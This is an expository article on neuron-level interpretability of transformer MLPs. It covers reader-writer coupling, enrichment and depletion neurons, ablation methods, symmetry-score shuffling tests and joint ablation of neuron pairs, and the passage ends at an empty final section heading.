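# Neuron pairing and neuron-level models: explaining neural networks below the level of the layer

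## What a layer-wise measurement shows and what it hides

Neuron-level analysis studies a neural network's individual hidden units, or neurons, to learn what makes each one respond, what its response adds to the rest of the computation, and how several of them combine. It is part of interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Much of that research studies whole layers, which are convenient because there are few enough to remove or measure one at a time. But a layer's output is the sum of contributions from thousands of neurons, so it can be small even when the individual contributions are large.

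### Neurons and the stream they write to

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through an activation function. Feucht and Bau (2024), in their course notes *Neuron Interpretation*, give the example of a neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, whose sum is 0.666 for the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Their activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the neuron's activation is also 0.666. A neighbouring neuron with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 has a sum of −3.018 on the same inputs, so it outputs zero. For inputs of a fixed length, the sum is greatest when the input points in the same direction as the weights, which is why researchers talk about the direction a neuron reads.

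In a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, neurons in different layers are connected only indirectly, through the residual stream. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector for each token through all its layers, and this vector is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. What each part adds to the stream is called its write, so the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus all the writes so far. Information stays in the stream unless a later write cancels it. After the last layer,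 an unembedding matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each token that could come next.

The neurons sit in the MLP, and its write is a sum over them. Leaving out constant bias terms, it is

m(x) = Σ_k φ(u_k·z) d_k

Here x is the stream as it reaches the MLP, z is the same vector after normalisation (a rescaling to a standard size), φ is the activation function, and k runs over the neurons. Each neuron has a reader u_k, the input direction that governs when it responds, and a writer d_k, the output direction it adds to the stream. The equation is exact. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) is an early statement of this view, with readers as the keys of a memory and writers as the values stored under them. The memory is "unnormalized" because the scores on its keys need not add up to one. The sum usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has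 dimensions, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

Many recent models use a gated MLP instead. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, list Llama, OLMo and Gemma among them. The formula becomes

m(x) = Σ_k φ(g_k·z) (u_k·z) d_k

so that each neuron has two input directions, a gate g_k and a linear input u_k, and multiplies what it gets from them. The function φ is usually SiLU or GELU. Both resemble ReLU but dip below zero for negative inputs, SiLU to −0.278 at the lowest and GELU to −0.170, as Dam and Gopalakrishnan note in *Closed Gates Leak* (2026), a preprint.

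Suppose a neuron's linear input is 3. If its gate input is 2, SiLU returns 1.76 and the neuron adds 5.28 times its writer to the stream. If the gate input is −1, the gate counts as closed, but SiLU returns −0.27 and the neuron subtracts 0.81 times its writer. An open gate with a negative linear input also subtracts. Gerstner and Schütze add that reversing the signs of both u_k and d_k doesn't change a neuron's behaviour, so the sign of an activation can't be interpreted without knowing which way the weights point.

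### Working with whole layers

The usual layer-wise methods treat a layer's whole write, or the whole stream vector after it, as one object:

- To remove a layer, an experimenter deletes its write and measures how much worse the model's predictions get.
- To probe a layer, one trains a small classifier on its vectors to predict some property of the text, such as whether it is in German.
- To compare two layers, one computes the cosine between their writes at each token (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones, −1 for opposite ones) and averages.

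*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the units used in causal studies of networks, recommends starting with layers when nobody yet knows where in a model a computation happens, but says that layers have "little explanatory power". Interventions on a full layer also tend to have side effects outside their target, and at the time of the survey researchers rarely removed a complete layer to study behaviour. Probing has a different weakness, which is that a classifier can succeed by using information in the vector that the network itself never uses.

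Comparing writes can still reveal real structure. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) defined a layer's contribution as the stream after it minus the stream before it, and computed cosines for every pair of layers over about 100,000 tokens. They found that adjacent layers partly cancel in five of seven model families, with an average cosine near −0.2. That is much further from zero than chance would typically produce. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. However, the cosine does not show which neurons produced it.

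There is still a decent argument for stopping at the layer, because later layers receive only the sum of what its neurons write. On a given input, in an unaltered model, two MLPs with the same total write have the same effect on everything after them, whatever their individual neurons wrote. So anyone who wants to go finer has to point to situations in which differences between the neurons matter even though the totals match.

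### When the parts cancel

Suppose two neurons, A and B, are in the same MLP, and e is a direction in the residual stream. On some sentence, A writes +3e, B writes −3e, and the other neurons write nothing, so the MLP's write is zero. Removing the whole MLP changes nothing. A probe trained on the write finds nothing along e, and the cosine with another layer's write is undefined because a zero vector has no direction. Removing A alone shifts the stream by −3e, which changes the input to every later component that reads e. Removing B alone shifts the stream by +3e.

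The two neurons can also stop cancelling without any intervention. Their input weights differ, so another sentence may drive A to 3 and B only to 1, and the MLP then writes +2e. Nothing measured on the first sentence predicts this. Averaging over many sentences helps only partly, because a write of +2e on half the sentences and −2e on the other half has a mean of zero. Editing and pruning also act on the model's weights, where A and B are separate, so a pruning method can delete A and leave B in place.

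Trained models contain this kind of cancellation, but between groups of neurons rather than within a single pair. Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured how much each MLP in ten gated models amplifies or shrinks a small change in its input, averaged over directions, and split the result exactly by neuron. In seven of the ten models, leaving out the neurons with closed gates brought the figure close to zero, between −0.023 and +0.022. Open neurons whose output weights point along their input weights expanded the part of the input they respond to, while those whose output weights point against their input weights contracted it, and the two effects nearly offset each other.

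Looking at the parts separately can also mislead. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a note on a one-layer transformer, describes a feature (a unit in a trained stand-in for the MLP) that responds strongly to newlines. Token position reaches this feature by two routes, one direct and one through attention, and the two inputs add up to a roughly constant amount, so position does not drive the feature. Someone who read only the weights would conclude that it does, because the largest positive weights into the feature come from token positions.

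### Three relations that go by the name of pairing

"Neuron pairing" is not one established method, and the word covers relations that have little to do with each other.

Neuron pairing can mean the pairing of a reader with a writer inside one neuron. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, a preprint by Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), explains why this relation needs its own measurement. In a toy ReLU MLP without normalisation, one neuron reads the first axis of a two-dimensional stream and writes against it, and another does the same on the second axis. On the input (2, 0), the MLP writes (−2, 0), which cancels the input when added to the stream. If the two writers are swapped, the same input produces (0, −2). The swap changes the function but leaves the set of readers and the set of writers unchanged, so any statistic computed from one set alone, such as the spread of their lengths, stays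 the same. The cosine between each neuron's own reader and writer changes from −1 to 0.

Neuron pairing can also mean studying two neurons in the same network together, as with A and B above, to see whether they cancel, whether one feeds the other through the stream, or whether removing both has a larger effect than the separate removals would suggest. This is difficult because there are so many pairs, about 134 million in a layer with 16,384 neurons. Mueller and colleagues cite this kind of combinatorial explosion as one reason researchers seldom study sets of neurons.

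In work that compares or merges models, pairing means matching a neuron in one network with its counterpart in another. Neurons can't be matched by number, because renumbering an MLP's neurons doesn't change what the network computes as long as each neuron keeps its own input and output weights. Neuron 17 of one model may therefore have nothing in common with neuron 17 of another. At least some neurons do have counterparts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) lists as a known empirical result that different networks contain many analogous neurons that respond to the same properties.

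### Whether a neuron is a unit worth studying

All of this assumes that individual neurons are sensible units to study. One could describe an MLP's activations along any set of axes, and it isn't obvious that we should prefer the neurons.

The residual stream has no preferred axes. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out, rotating it leaves the model's behavior unchanged if every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match. Inside the MLP, the axes do matter, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, so rotating back returns (1, −1). *Toy Models of Superposition* calls axes that matter in this way a privileged basis, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues argue that such a basis encourages features, the properties of the input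 that a network represents, to line up with single neurons.

Some evidence suggests that this happens in language models. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) used sparse probing, in which a classifier may read only a small, fixed number of neurons. When limited to one, the classifier found neurons in middle layers that track features such as whether the text is Python code. Single neurons also predicted features better than random linear combinations of neurons did. Feucht and Bau, who describe that work, also report a causal result from a vision model that classifies scenes. Switching off one unit that responded to snow cut the model's accuracy on ski resorts by 9–10%.

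The same search through language models found early-layer neurons that respond to several rare phrases. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues write that it seems rare for a neuron in a large language model to correspond to one clean feature. They attribute this to superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons, so one neuron helps represent several of them.

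Their demonstration uses very small networks trained on synthetic data. One of them had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, with many present at once, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. At 90% sparsity, when each feature is usually absent, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at 0.31 on each of its neighbours. A nonlinearity can filter out this interference as long as few features are present at the same time. The method works much better with more dimensions, because a space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

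It is unclear how far the toy results carry over to real models, as the paper acknowledges. But space in a transformer's residual stream is clearly tight. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

If features are spread over combinations of neurons, a single neuron is a poor unit for naming concepts. This is why researchers use sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of features and re-express activations as the few that are active. A polysemantic neuron is still part of the mechanism, and anyone can inspect its weights or switch off its output. Showing what a neuron means therefore takes separate evidence from showing what it does to the residual stream, and evidence of its effect is often much easier to get.

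### Switching a component off

The standard way to make a layer-wise measurement is ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with some other value, running the model again, and comparing the outputs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines the common forms for a component of any size, from one neuron to an entire layer. If A(x) is the component's value on an input x, zero ablation replaces A(x) with zero, mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with A(x′), its value on another input x′ drawn at random from the same set.

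Zero, mean and resample ablation can give quite different results for one neuron. If a neuron's activation is 4, 5 or 6 equally often and is 6 on the current sentence, zero ablation removes six units of its output, mean ablation removes one, and resampling removes zero, one or two, depending on the draw. At least four of those six units are present on every sentence, so later layers have never run without them. Zeroing the neuron therefore measures both the loss of what was particular to this sentence and the disruption caused by removing a constant.

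*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zero ablation is known as the more aggressive choice because zeroing even an irrelevant component can push relevant ones in later layers outside their normal operating range. Li and Janson distinguish deletion, which removes information about the input, from spoofing, which inserts a value that misleads later layers. Comparisons of ablation methods depend largely on how much spoofing each method allows.

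An ablation result also depends on whether the experimenter lets later layers react. A neuron's direct effect is what its write contributes to the logits with every other write held fixed. One can get close to it from the weights alone, by multiplying the writer by the unembedding matrix and scaling by the activation. The total effect, as studies of ablation commonly use the term, is the change in the logits when one ablates the neuron and all later layers recompute from the altered stream. (The survey by Mueller and colleagues uses the words differently. There, "total effect" is the result of changing the model's input, and intervening on a component yields an "indirect effect".)

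In the last MLP, a neuron's direct and total effects are the same, apart from the final normalisation. In earlier layers, the total effect can be larger or smaller than the direct effect. Suppose a neuron's output directly adds 2 to the logit for "Paris", and a later MLP responds to that output by adding −1.5. The direct effect is 2 and the total effect is 0.5. Another neuron may write along a direction that changes no logit directly and still have a large total effect, because later neurons read that direction.

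The second situation seems to be more common. Oh and colleagues surveyed every neuron in three 405-million-parameter models they had trained and found that most act through later-layer components that read their output. Few neurons affect the logits directly, and those are mostly in the last layers. Later layers can also cancel a neuron's direct contribution, so the researchers checked the neuron's projection onto the vocabulary against the effect of removing it entirely.

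Fully removing a neuron can also hide its importance. Later components sometimes compensate for a missing earlier one, an effect usually called self-repair, which Patrawala and colleagues discuss. A neuron that contributed substantially in the intact model can then show only a small total effect.

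## Pairing a neuron's input weights with its output weights

A neuron reads from and writes to the same stream, so its input weights can be compared directly with its output weights. The simplest measure is the cosine between them, called the input-output cosine. When a neuron fires, it adds more of the direction that made it fire if the cosine is positive, and removes some of that direction if the cosine is negative. If the cosine is near zero, it writes in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one it reads. For example, if a neuron's input and output weights both have length 1 and their cosine is −0.8, an activation of 2 changes the stream by −1.6 along the input weights and by 1.2 along a direction perpendicular to them.

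### An unexplained pattern in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared this cosine with each neuron's firing rate, the share of tokens on which its activation is above zero, in two sizes of GPT-2 and in Pythia-160M. Almost all the neurons that fired very often had input and output weights pointing in nearly opposite directions. Most of these neurons were in the first quarter of the network, and few had close counterparts in models trained from other random seeds.

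The cosines also seemed to stop at about ±0.8. Even at that limit, 36% of a writer's squared length is perpendicular to the reader, so hardly any neuron only copies or only erases what it reads. Gurnee and colleagues listed both observations among results they did not fully understand. A footnote in *Toy Models of Superposition* had already suggested that negative cosines might be a way to delete information under certain conditions, as Gerstner and Schütze point out, but nobody had followed up on it.

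The tendency towards negative cosines between neurons' input and output weights doesn't depend on a few extreme neurons. Dam and Gopalakrishnan report median cosines of −0.36 for Pythia-160M and about −0.10 for GPT-2 and GPT-2 medium.

### Enrichment and depletion in gated models

A neuron in a gated MLP has three weight vectors (gate, linear input and output), which give three pairwise cosines. Gerstner and Schütze sorted neurons by two of them, the cosine between linear input and output and the absolute value of the gate-output cosine. They ignored the sign of the gate-output cosine because reversing both the linear input and output vectors flips it but doesn't change what the neuron computes. They counted a cosine as clearly different from zero when it was above 0.5 or below -0.5.

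| Linear input and output | Gate-output cosine large | Gate-output cosine near zero |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine above 0.5 | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
| Cosine below −0.5 | depletion | conditional depletion |
| Cosine in between | proportional change | orthogonal output |

The running example is a direction for "review" as the next word. A conditional enrichment neuron might have its linear input and its output along "review", while its gate responds to signs that the next word should be a verb. When the gate is open, the neuron strengthens the stream's existing "review" component, whether positive or negative. A conditional depletion neuron with the same gate pushes that component towards zero. In a proportional change neuron, the gate and the output lie along "review" and the linear input responds to the expected verb, so the neuron raises or lowers "review" by an amount that depends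 on how strongly the stream indicates a verb.

They applied the scheme to 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, the largest with 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons wrote along or against a direction they read, and in layers 7 to 11 about half did. More than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, the median input-output cosine was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last layers, which also contained more depletion and proportional change neurons.

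These shares depend on a high threshold. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, while unrelated directions in a stream with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine much closer to zero. When Gerstner and Schütze plotted every neuron separately, they found no cluster around zero, and many neurons labelled "orthogonal output" belonged to clusters centred above or below it. So for most neurons, the cosine between input and output weights tends to be positive or negative rather than zero, and the 25% counts only those for which it is large.

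Gate and linear input were usually close to perpendicular. Case studies suggested that some neurons use the two to check for one concept twice, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking, rather than to combine two unrelated conditions. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, are perpendicular, but both have a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1), so a neuron can use both to check for a concept in that direction. If both inputs used (1, 0), the neuron would have a positive activation on half of the plane. With one input on each axis, it has a strong positive activation only in the quarter where both coordinates are positive. In OLMo-7B, a late conditional enrichment neuron promotes "well" when its gate and linear input both indicate that "well" is already in the stream. Its strongest activation in a sample of 20 million tokens came on "Oh", just before "well". Gerstner and Schütze chose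 these cases because they were interpretable and took all of them from the last layers, so double checking may be less common elsewhere.

GPT-2 shows the reverse order over depth, with its opposed neurons mostly in early layers. Gerstner and Schütze concluded that gated models are organised quite differently inside. They proposed that the early enrichment neurons add concepts related to what the stream already represents (turning "Ireland" into something that also suggests "Dublin") and that the late depletion neurons remove what the next-token prediction doesn't need. They left the ablation experiments that could test this to later work. Newer papers call a neuron with a positive cosine "strengthening" and one with a negative cosine "weakening", terms that Oh and colleagues take from a 2026 paper by Gerstner and others. All these labels describe the weights and may not describe what the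 neuron does on real text.

### How an MLP responds to a small change

The cosine ignores the normalisation and the activation function, which both come between the stream and a neuron's output. When a neuron is on the flat part of its activation function, its output barely changes with its input, whatever its weights are. Oh and colleagues include both steps by asking what happens when the stream x changes by a small amount δ.

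The activation of neuron h changes by ũ_h·δ. The vector ũ_h is the neuron's effective reader: its input weights, multiplied by the slope of the activation function at the current input and carried back through the normalisation. Since the neuron writes along d_h, its output changes by d_h(ũ_h·δ). Adding up all the neurons gives the change in the MLP's write as J(x)δ, where

J(x) = Σ_h d_h ũ_h(x)ᵀ

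This matrix is the Jacobian of the write. Its entry in row a and column b is how much coordinate a of the write changes per unit change in coordinate b of the stream. The matrix is square because the MLP reads from and writes to the same stream.

Averaging the effective reader over a panel of inputs gives ū_h, and from it the paper defines the pairing coordinate

m_h = ū_h·d_h = |ū_h| |d_h| cos θ_h

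with θ_h the angle between the two vectors. A neuron is opposed if m_h is negative and amplifying otherwise. If a neuron's averaged reader is (1, 0) and its writer is (−0.5, 0), then m_h is −0.5, and raising the first coordinate of the stream by 0.1 makes the neuron write 0.05 less along it. Both lengths stay in the definition because the m_h of a layer's neurons then add up to the trace of its averaged Jacobian, the sum of the diagonal entries. A neuron with a cosine of −0.7 that hardly ever responds contributes little to that sum, while one with a cosine of −0.3 and long vectors can contribute a lot. The paper calls the 16 neurons with the largest m_h in absolute value a layer's core.

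A negative m_h doesn't guarantee that the layer shrinks a disturbance. If the writer were (−3, 0) instead, the layer would turn a disturbance of +1 into −2.

### A score for the whole assignment

The pairing coordinate looks at one neuron at a time. To compare the whole assignment of writers to readers with other possible assignments, Oh and colleagues use a single number, the symmetry score. They split J into a symmetric part S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric part K = (J − Jᵀ)/2, and define

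C(J) = (|S|² − |K|²) / (|S|² + |K|²) = ⟨J, Jᵀ⟩ / |J|²

where |·|² is the sum of the squared entries and ⟨J, Jᵀ⟩ multiplies each entry of J by its mirror image across the diagonal and adds up the products. The score is 1 when changing coordinate a moves the write along b exactly as much as changing b moves it along a, for every pair of coordinates. It is −1 when the two effects are always equal and opposite.

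For a single neuron, C is cos² θ, so it is 1 whether the writer points in the same direction as the reader or in the opposite direction. The sign of the alignment is given by m_h.

In a three-neuron example, the effective readers are the three axes e1, e2 and e3, and the writers are −e1, −e2 and −e3.

| Who writes what | Trace | C |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron writes against its own reader | −3 | 1 |
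| Neurons 1 and 2 swap writers | −1 | 1 |
| Writers move round in a cycle (1 gets −e2, 2 gets −e3, 3 gets −e1) | 0 | 0 |
| Original pairing, with all writers reversed | +3 | 1 |

With the original pairing, J is minus the identity matrix. Its diagonal sums to −3, and it equals its own transpose, so C is 3/3 = 1. After the cycle, J still has three entries of −1, so |J|² is still 3. None of these entries is on the diagonal, so the trace becomes zero. The entry mirroring each one across the diagonal is zero, so C also becomes zero.

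The first three assignments in the table contain the same readers and the same writers, so no statistic computed from the readers alone or the writers alone can distinguish these assignments, as with the swapped writers in the toy MLP. This includes the singular values of the matrix the readers form and the angles between the readers.

Swapping the two writers leaves C at 1 because neurons 1 and 2 now read each other's output, which also makes J symmetric. Such mutual reading is common in trained models. Oh and colleagues attribute only about a third of ⟨J, Jᵀ⟩ in the middle layers of their 405-million-parameter models to neurons' own reader-writer pairs, and the rest to pairs of neurons that read each other's output.

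### Shuffling the writers 999 times

Random initialisation draws readers and writers independently, so at the start of training every assignment is equally likely. The re-pairing test checks whether that could still be true after training. With the inputs held fixed, the test computes C at eight token positions and averages it over positions and layers. It then shuffles the writers among the readers within each layer and recomputes the average, 999 times. The p-value is (1 + k)/1,000, where k is the number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real assignment, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.001.

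Oh and colleagues trained non-gated GELU models on web text in three sizes, which they call tiny (29 million parameters, four layers), small (124 million, 12 layers) and medium (405 million, 24 layers), and compared three random seeds of each. Every trained model scored higher than all 999 of its shuffles, while untrained models scored within the range of theirs. Combining the readers of one trained medium model with the writers of another gave scores close to the shuffled ones, so the correspondence is specific to each training run.

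About 99% of the gap between the real score and the shuffled average remained when shuffling was restricted to neurons with similar reader activity and similar writer length, so the gap can't be explained by active readers tending to have long writers. The gap also appears in released models. In the Pythia family, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, every layer scores above the mean of its shuffles at the end of training, although the median gap is 0.25 for the 410-million-parameter model and only 0.12 for the largest.

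The test shows that training couples a neuron's input weights to its output weights, but not that the coupling has anything to do with language. A small autoencoder trained on images of handwritten digits also passed, as did language models trained on text whose tokens had been randomly shuffled. Models trained on real text differ from these in the direction of the coupling.

### Most neurons write against what they read

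Across the three medium models, 83.2% of all neurons and 98.5% of neurons in the cores were opposed, compared with half at initialisation. The 83.2% figure was calculated from readers averaged over eight token positions, which is too few to determine the sign of weakly coupled neurons. Oh and colleagues determined those signs using a panel of 4,096 positions, and elsewhere they report that about 95% of neurons in the medium models were opposed.

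The few amplifying core neurons are at the ends of the network, mostly in the last two layers of the medium models and in the last layer of OLMo-1B, a released gated model. Coupling is concentrated but not confined to the cores. In each layer of the medium models, between 133 and 471 of the 4,096 neurons account for half of the summed squared m_h. Together, a layer's neurons oppose most changes to its input. In the fifth through twenty-first layers, more than nine tenths of the energy in the symmetric part of J lies along directions in which the MLP opposes a change, compared with about half if the writers were shuffled.

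Opposed cores form only when the training text preserves some word order. When the researchers trained on web text in random token order, the strong pairs never formed. They then shuffled chunks of text while keeping the token order within each chunk. With two-token chunks, the summed m_h of the cores reached a tenth of its normal value. It reached more than half with chunks of four and about four fifths with chunks of eight. With chunks of 32, the cores looked normal. Dependencies a few words long are therefore enough for the cores to form, but which property of ordered text matters is still unknown.

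The sign also settles long before the coupling gets strong. The cores of the inner layers settled into a mostly opposed state at around step 200 in five GPT-2 replications from different seeds, the kind of model in which Gurnee and colleagues first saw the opposed neurons. The coupling in those layers was then about 1% of its final size, and it took some 20,000 steps to reach half. The training signal is visible in a medium model at step 100, when the gradient was pushing 55–56% of writers against their readers. By step 1,000, 97% of neurons were opposed and the pushes had evened out.

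The constantly firing neurons in GPT-2 may be an extreme case of the opposition found in most neurons. A neuron that fires often spends more time where the activation function is steep, so its effective reader tends to be longer, and Oh and colleagues found opposition strongest among neurons with long effective readers. Their paper leaves open why training leads to opposition and what opposition does for later layers.

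### Writers grow back, but the loss doesn't wait for them

To test whether training makes the pairing, Oh and colleagues broke it partway through training in the tiny models. At one of four points, they shuffled the writers along with the optimizer's running averages for them, then resumed training on the same batches as an undisturbed copy.

When the researchers shuffled the output weights among neurons, each neuron's output weights turned towards those that its input weights had been paired with in the unshuffled copy. The input weights mostly stayed the same, and hardly any turned to match their new output weights. When the researchers shuffled the input weights instead, the output weights again changed to match them. This makes sense because the gradient for a neuron's output weights is an average over the tokens on which the neuron fires, and the input weights determine which tokens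 those are.

The writers regrew only partially, ending with cosines between 0.2 and 0.6 to those in the undisturbed copy. The loss recovered sooner and more fully. Nine tenths of the loss gap had closed before the writers were halfway to where they ended up. After the three earlier breaks, the final loss came within 0.004 nats of the undisturbed run, but after the latest break, the gap had not closed when training ended. (A nat is the unit of prediction loss with natural logarithms; guessing uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8 nats.)

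So a model can predict about equally well with a different assignment, which means the particular pairing a run arrives at can't be necessary for its performance. This weakens any argument that a network relies on a pairing because training produced it. Some pairing of the same general kind may still be needed, since the models with shuffled writers rebuilt one.

### Reading every neuron as a pair

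For their census of the medium models, Oh and colleagues recorded which contexts make each of the 294,912 neurons fire, how its output affects its own reader and those in later layers, and how much it directly changes the next-token logits when it fires most strongly. They counted this change as material if it exceeded a quarter of the gap between the two highest logits. If those logits were 12 and 10, for example, the threshold would be 0.5.

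The paper classes about 71% of neurons as stream couples. Their output opposes the reader that activated them, and readers in the next layers respond to it, but it changes the logits by less than the threshold. About 8% of neurons change the logits by more than the threshold, and five in six of these are in the last quarter of the network. Another 8% handle numbers, dates, citations or non-Latin scripts. About 10% change the logits slightly, and the remaining 3% have no clear label.

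These proportions limit what one can learn by projecting a writer onto the vocabulary and reading off the tokens it promotes. According to the paper, this method describes only the one neuron in twelve whose direct effect is large enough to matter. The effect on later layers fades with distance. Four layers later, a contribution has about three fifths of the effect that one would predict from the stream alone, and twelve layers later it has about a fifth.

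The census percentages are less certain than they look. Language models wrote the descriptions and assigned the classes, though only measurements set the numerical boundaries. A second model labelled 1,000 neurons per seed and agreed with the first on the family 92% of the time and on the finer class 76% of the time. The largest class, about 29% of all neurons, is called "opaque-trigger stream writer", so for many neurons the reading gave no clear account of what activates them. The choice of cutoff also affects the results. By measurement alone, 10.6% of neurons exceed the cutoff of 0.25 of the gap, compared with 16.8% at 0.20 and 7.0% at 0.30.

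Only a few opposed neurons seem to delete the concept they detect. In a model trained on books, some neurons respond to female names and titles, and their writers suppress "her" and "she". But when a neuron's reader is projected onto the vocabulary, the tokens it promotes overlap with those the writer suppresses in just under a quarter of cases. For example, one opposed neuron in layer 19 of a medium model responds to words such as "algae", "bacteria" and "hemoglobin", while its writer promotes "them", "the" and "a".

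Opposed neurons also don't generally work against the right answer. The researchers removed opposed core neurons one at a time and reran the later layers without them. Of 381 such neurons in a medium model, 40 clearly raised the correct token's logit and 68 clearly lowered it. In OLMo-1B, 85 of 243 clearly raised it and 15 clearly lowered it. Opposition describes a neuron's effect along one direction of the stream, and a neuron can push back along that direction while helping the prediction.

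### Flipping writers and removing the part along the reader

To test how much the network depends on opposition, Oh and colleagues changed the writers of trained medium models without further training. In one experiment, they reversed the writers of the 16 most opposed neurons in each layer, or 0.4% of the total. This raised the loss by 0.20 nats per token more than reversing the writers of other neurons with similar activity and size, and it shifted the model's output towards common tokens. Reversing the writers of amplifying neurons also raised the loss more than matched reversals did, but it produced no clear shift in token frequency.

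In another experiment, deleting the part of each writer parallel to its averaged reader, while keeping the perpendicular part, had a much larger effect. Doing this one layer at a time raised the loss by between 0.004 and 0.59 nats, while deleting a random component of the same size raised it by at most 0.01. Deleting the parallel part in all layers at once raised the loss by 21 to 22 nats, about twice the loss of uniform guessing, so the model had become confidently wrong.

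Most of this damage comes from losing a damping effect that the neurons produce jointly, so it doesn't show that pairing is vital. The readers in a layer share a common direction, roughly their average, and the neurons together damp the stream along it. Removing only that shared component from every writer raised the loss by 6.0 to 6.1 nats, summed over single-layer edits. Removing the rest of the parallel part, which is specific to individual pairs, raised it by 0.37 to 0.39. Any set of neurons can produce the shared damping together, and about six tenths of it survives shuffling the writers. Giving each neuron's parallel part to a different neuron, which keeps most of the shared damping, raised the loss only about a sixth as much as removing those parts.

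The fairest way to test the pairing itself is to compare shuffles that disturb the network equally. In six further tiny models, the researchers matched shuffles for how much they changed the weights, the Jacobian and the MLP's output. In all six, the shuffles that damaged the symmetry score more also raised the loss more, by 0.004 to 0.009 nats. This effect is tiny compared with what the deletion experiment would suggest, and nobody has yet measured it in a larger model.

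### Why gated models need separate treatment

In the small and medium GELU models, the weights alone usually predict the sign of m_h. It matches the sign of the inner product between a neuron's raw input and output weights for 99% of neurons in the small models and 96% in the medium ones. This agreement does not hold in gated models, because the gate's value multiplies the linear input and can be negative.

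Suppose a gated neuron reads and writes along e1, and its gate weights are perpendicular to e1. Its weights make it a clear conditional enrichment neuron. Leaving out normalisation, its effect along e1 equals the gate's value, which with SiLU is 1.76 for a gate input of 2 and −0.27 for a gate input of −1. If the gate input is 2 on a tenth of tokens and −1 on the rest, its average effect is 0.18 − 0.24 = −0.06, so the neuron counts as opposed.

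This happens on a large scale in OLMo-1B. Oh and colleagues found that only 0.5% of the neurons in its first layer are opposed when judged by their weights alone, but 99.5% are opposed when the gate is included. During training, the share of neurons in the first quarter of the network on which the two measures agreed fell from 80% to 17%, while the share whose gate is closed on average rose from 18% to 84%. When the researchers left out the contributions from tokens with a negative gate, agreement was at least 90% in every gated model they checked.

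The re-pairing test still works for gated models when it uses effective readers. A small gated model scored higher than all its shuffles, though the gap was only about a third as large as in a matching GELU model.

OLMo-1B is also one of the 12 models in which Gerstner and Schütze found enrichment dominating the early-middle layers. Their classification of its weights can be correct while many of those neurons, on ordinary text, mostly weaken what they read. If so, part of the contrast they drew between gated models and GPT-2 is a difference in weights more than in behaviour. In every gated model that Dam and Gopalakrishnan examined, strengthening neurons with closed gates accounted for most or all of an MLP's damping of what the previous layer wrote.

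## Two neurons together: joint ablation and paths between neurons

Removing neurons one at a time gives each neuron a number, and it is tempting to add those numbers up to predict what removing several would do. The sum can be wrong because the effect of removing one neuron may depend on whether another is still there. To check this for neurons i and j, one runs the model intact, without i, without j and without both. Let F be the output of interest, such as the correct token's logit, and let ΔF be the amount by which F falls after an ablation. The interaction term is

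I_ij = ΔF(i,j) − ΔF(i) − ΔF(j)

The interaction between two neurons is zero when removing both harms performance as much as the two separate removals combined, positive when it does more harm, and negative when it does less.

### Redundant and cancelling neurons

Suppose two neurons have activations a and b, and the output is F = a + b − ab. If both activations are 1, F is 1. Removing either neuron alone leaves F at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. The interaction term is the drop from removing both minus the drops from removing each alone, which is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. Someone who removed only one neuron at a time would conclude that neither matters.

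Neurons A and B from earlier are a cancelling pair, since they write +3e and −3e. Suppose F falls by 1 for every unit the stream moves along e, in either direction. Removing A or B alone lowers F by 3, and removing both leaves F unchanged, so the interaction term is 0 − 3 − 3 = −6. The single removals make both neurons look important, although on this input the model works just as well without the pair.

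The result depends on what F measures. If F is the stream's component along e, removing A lowers it by 3 and removing B raises it by 3, so the interaction term is 0 − 3 + 3 = 0. Two neurons can therefore cancel completely without interacting. The sign convention also varies between papers. *Hedonic Neurons* (2025), which scores pairs of MLP neurons by joint ablation, uses negative values for redundancy and positive values for cooperation.

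### Where interactions come from

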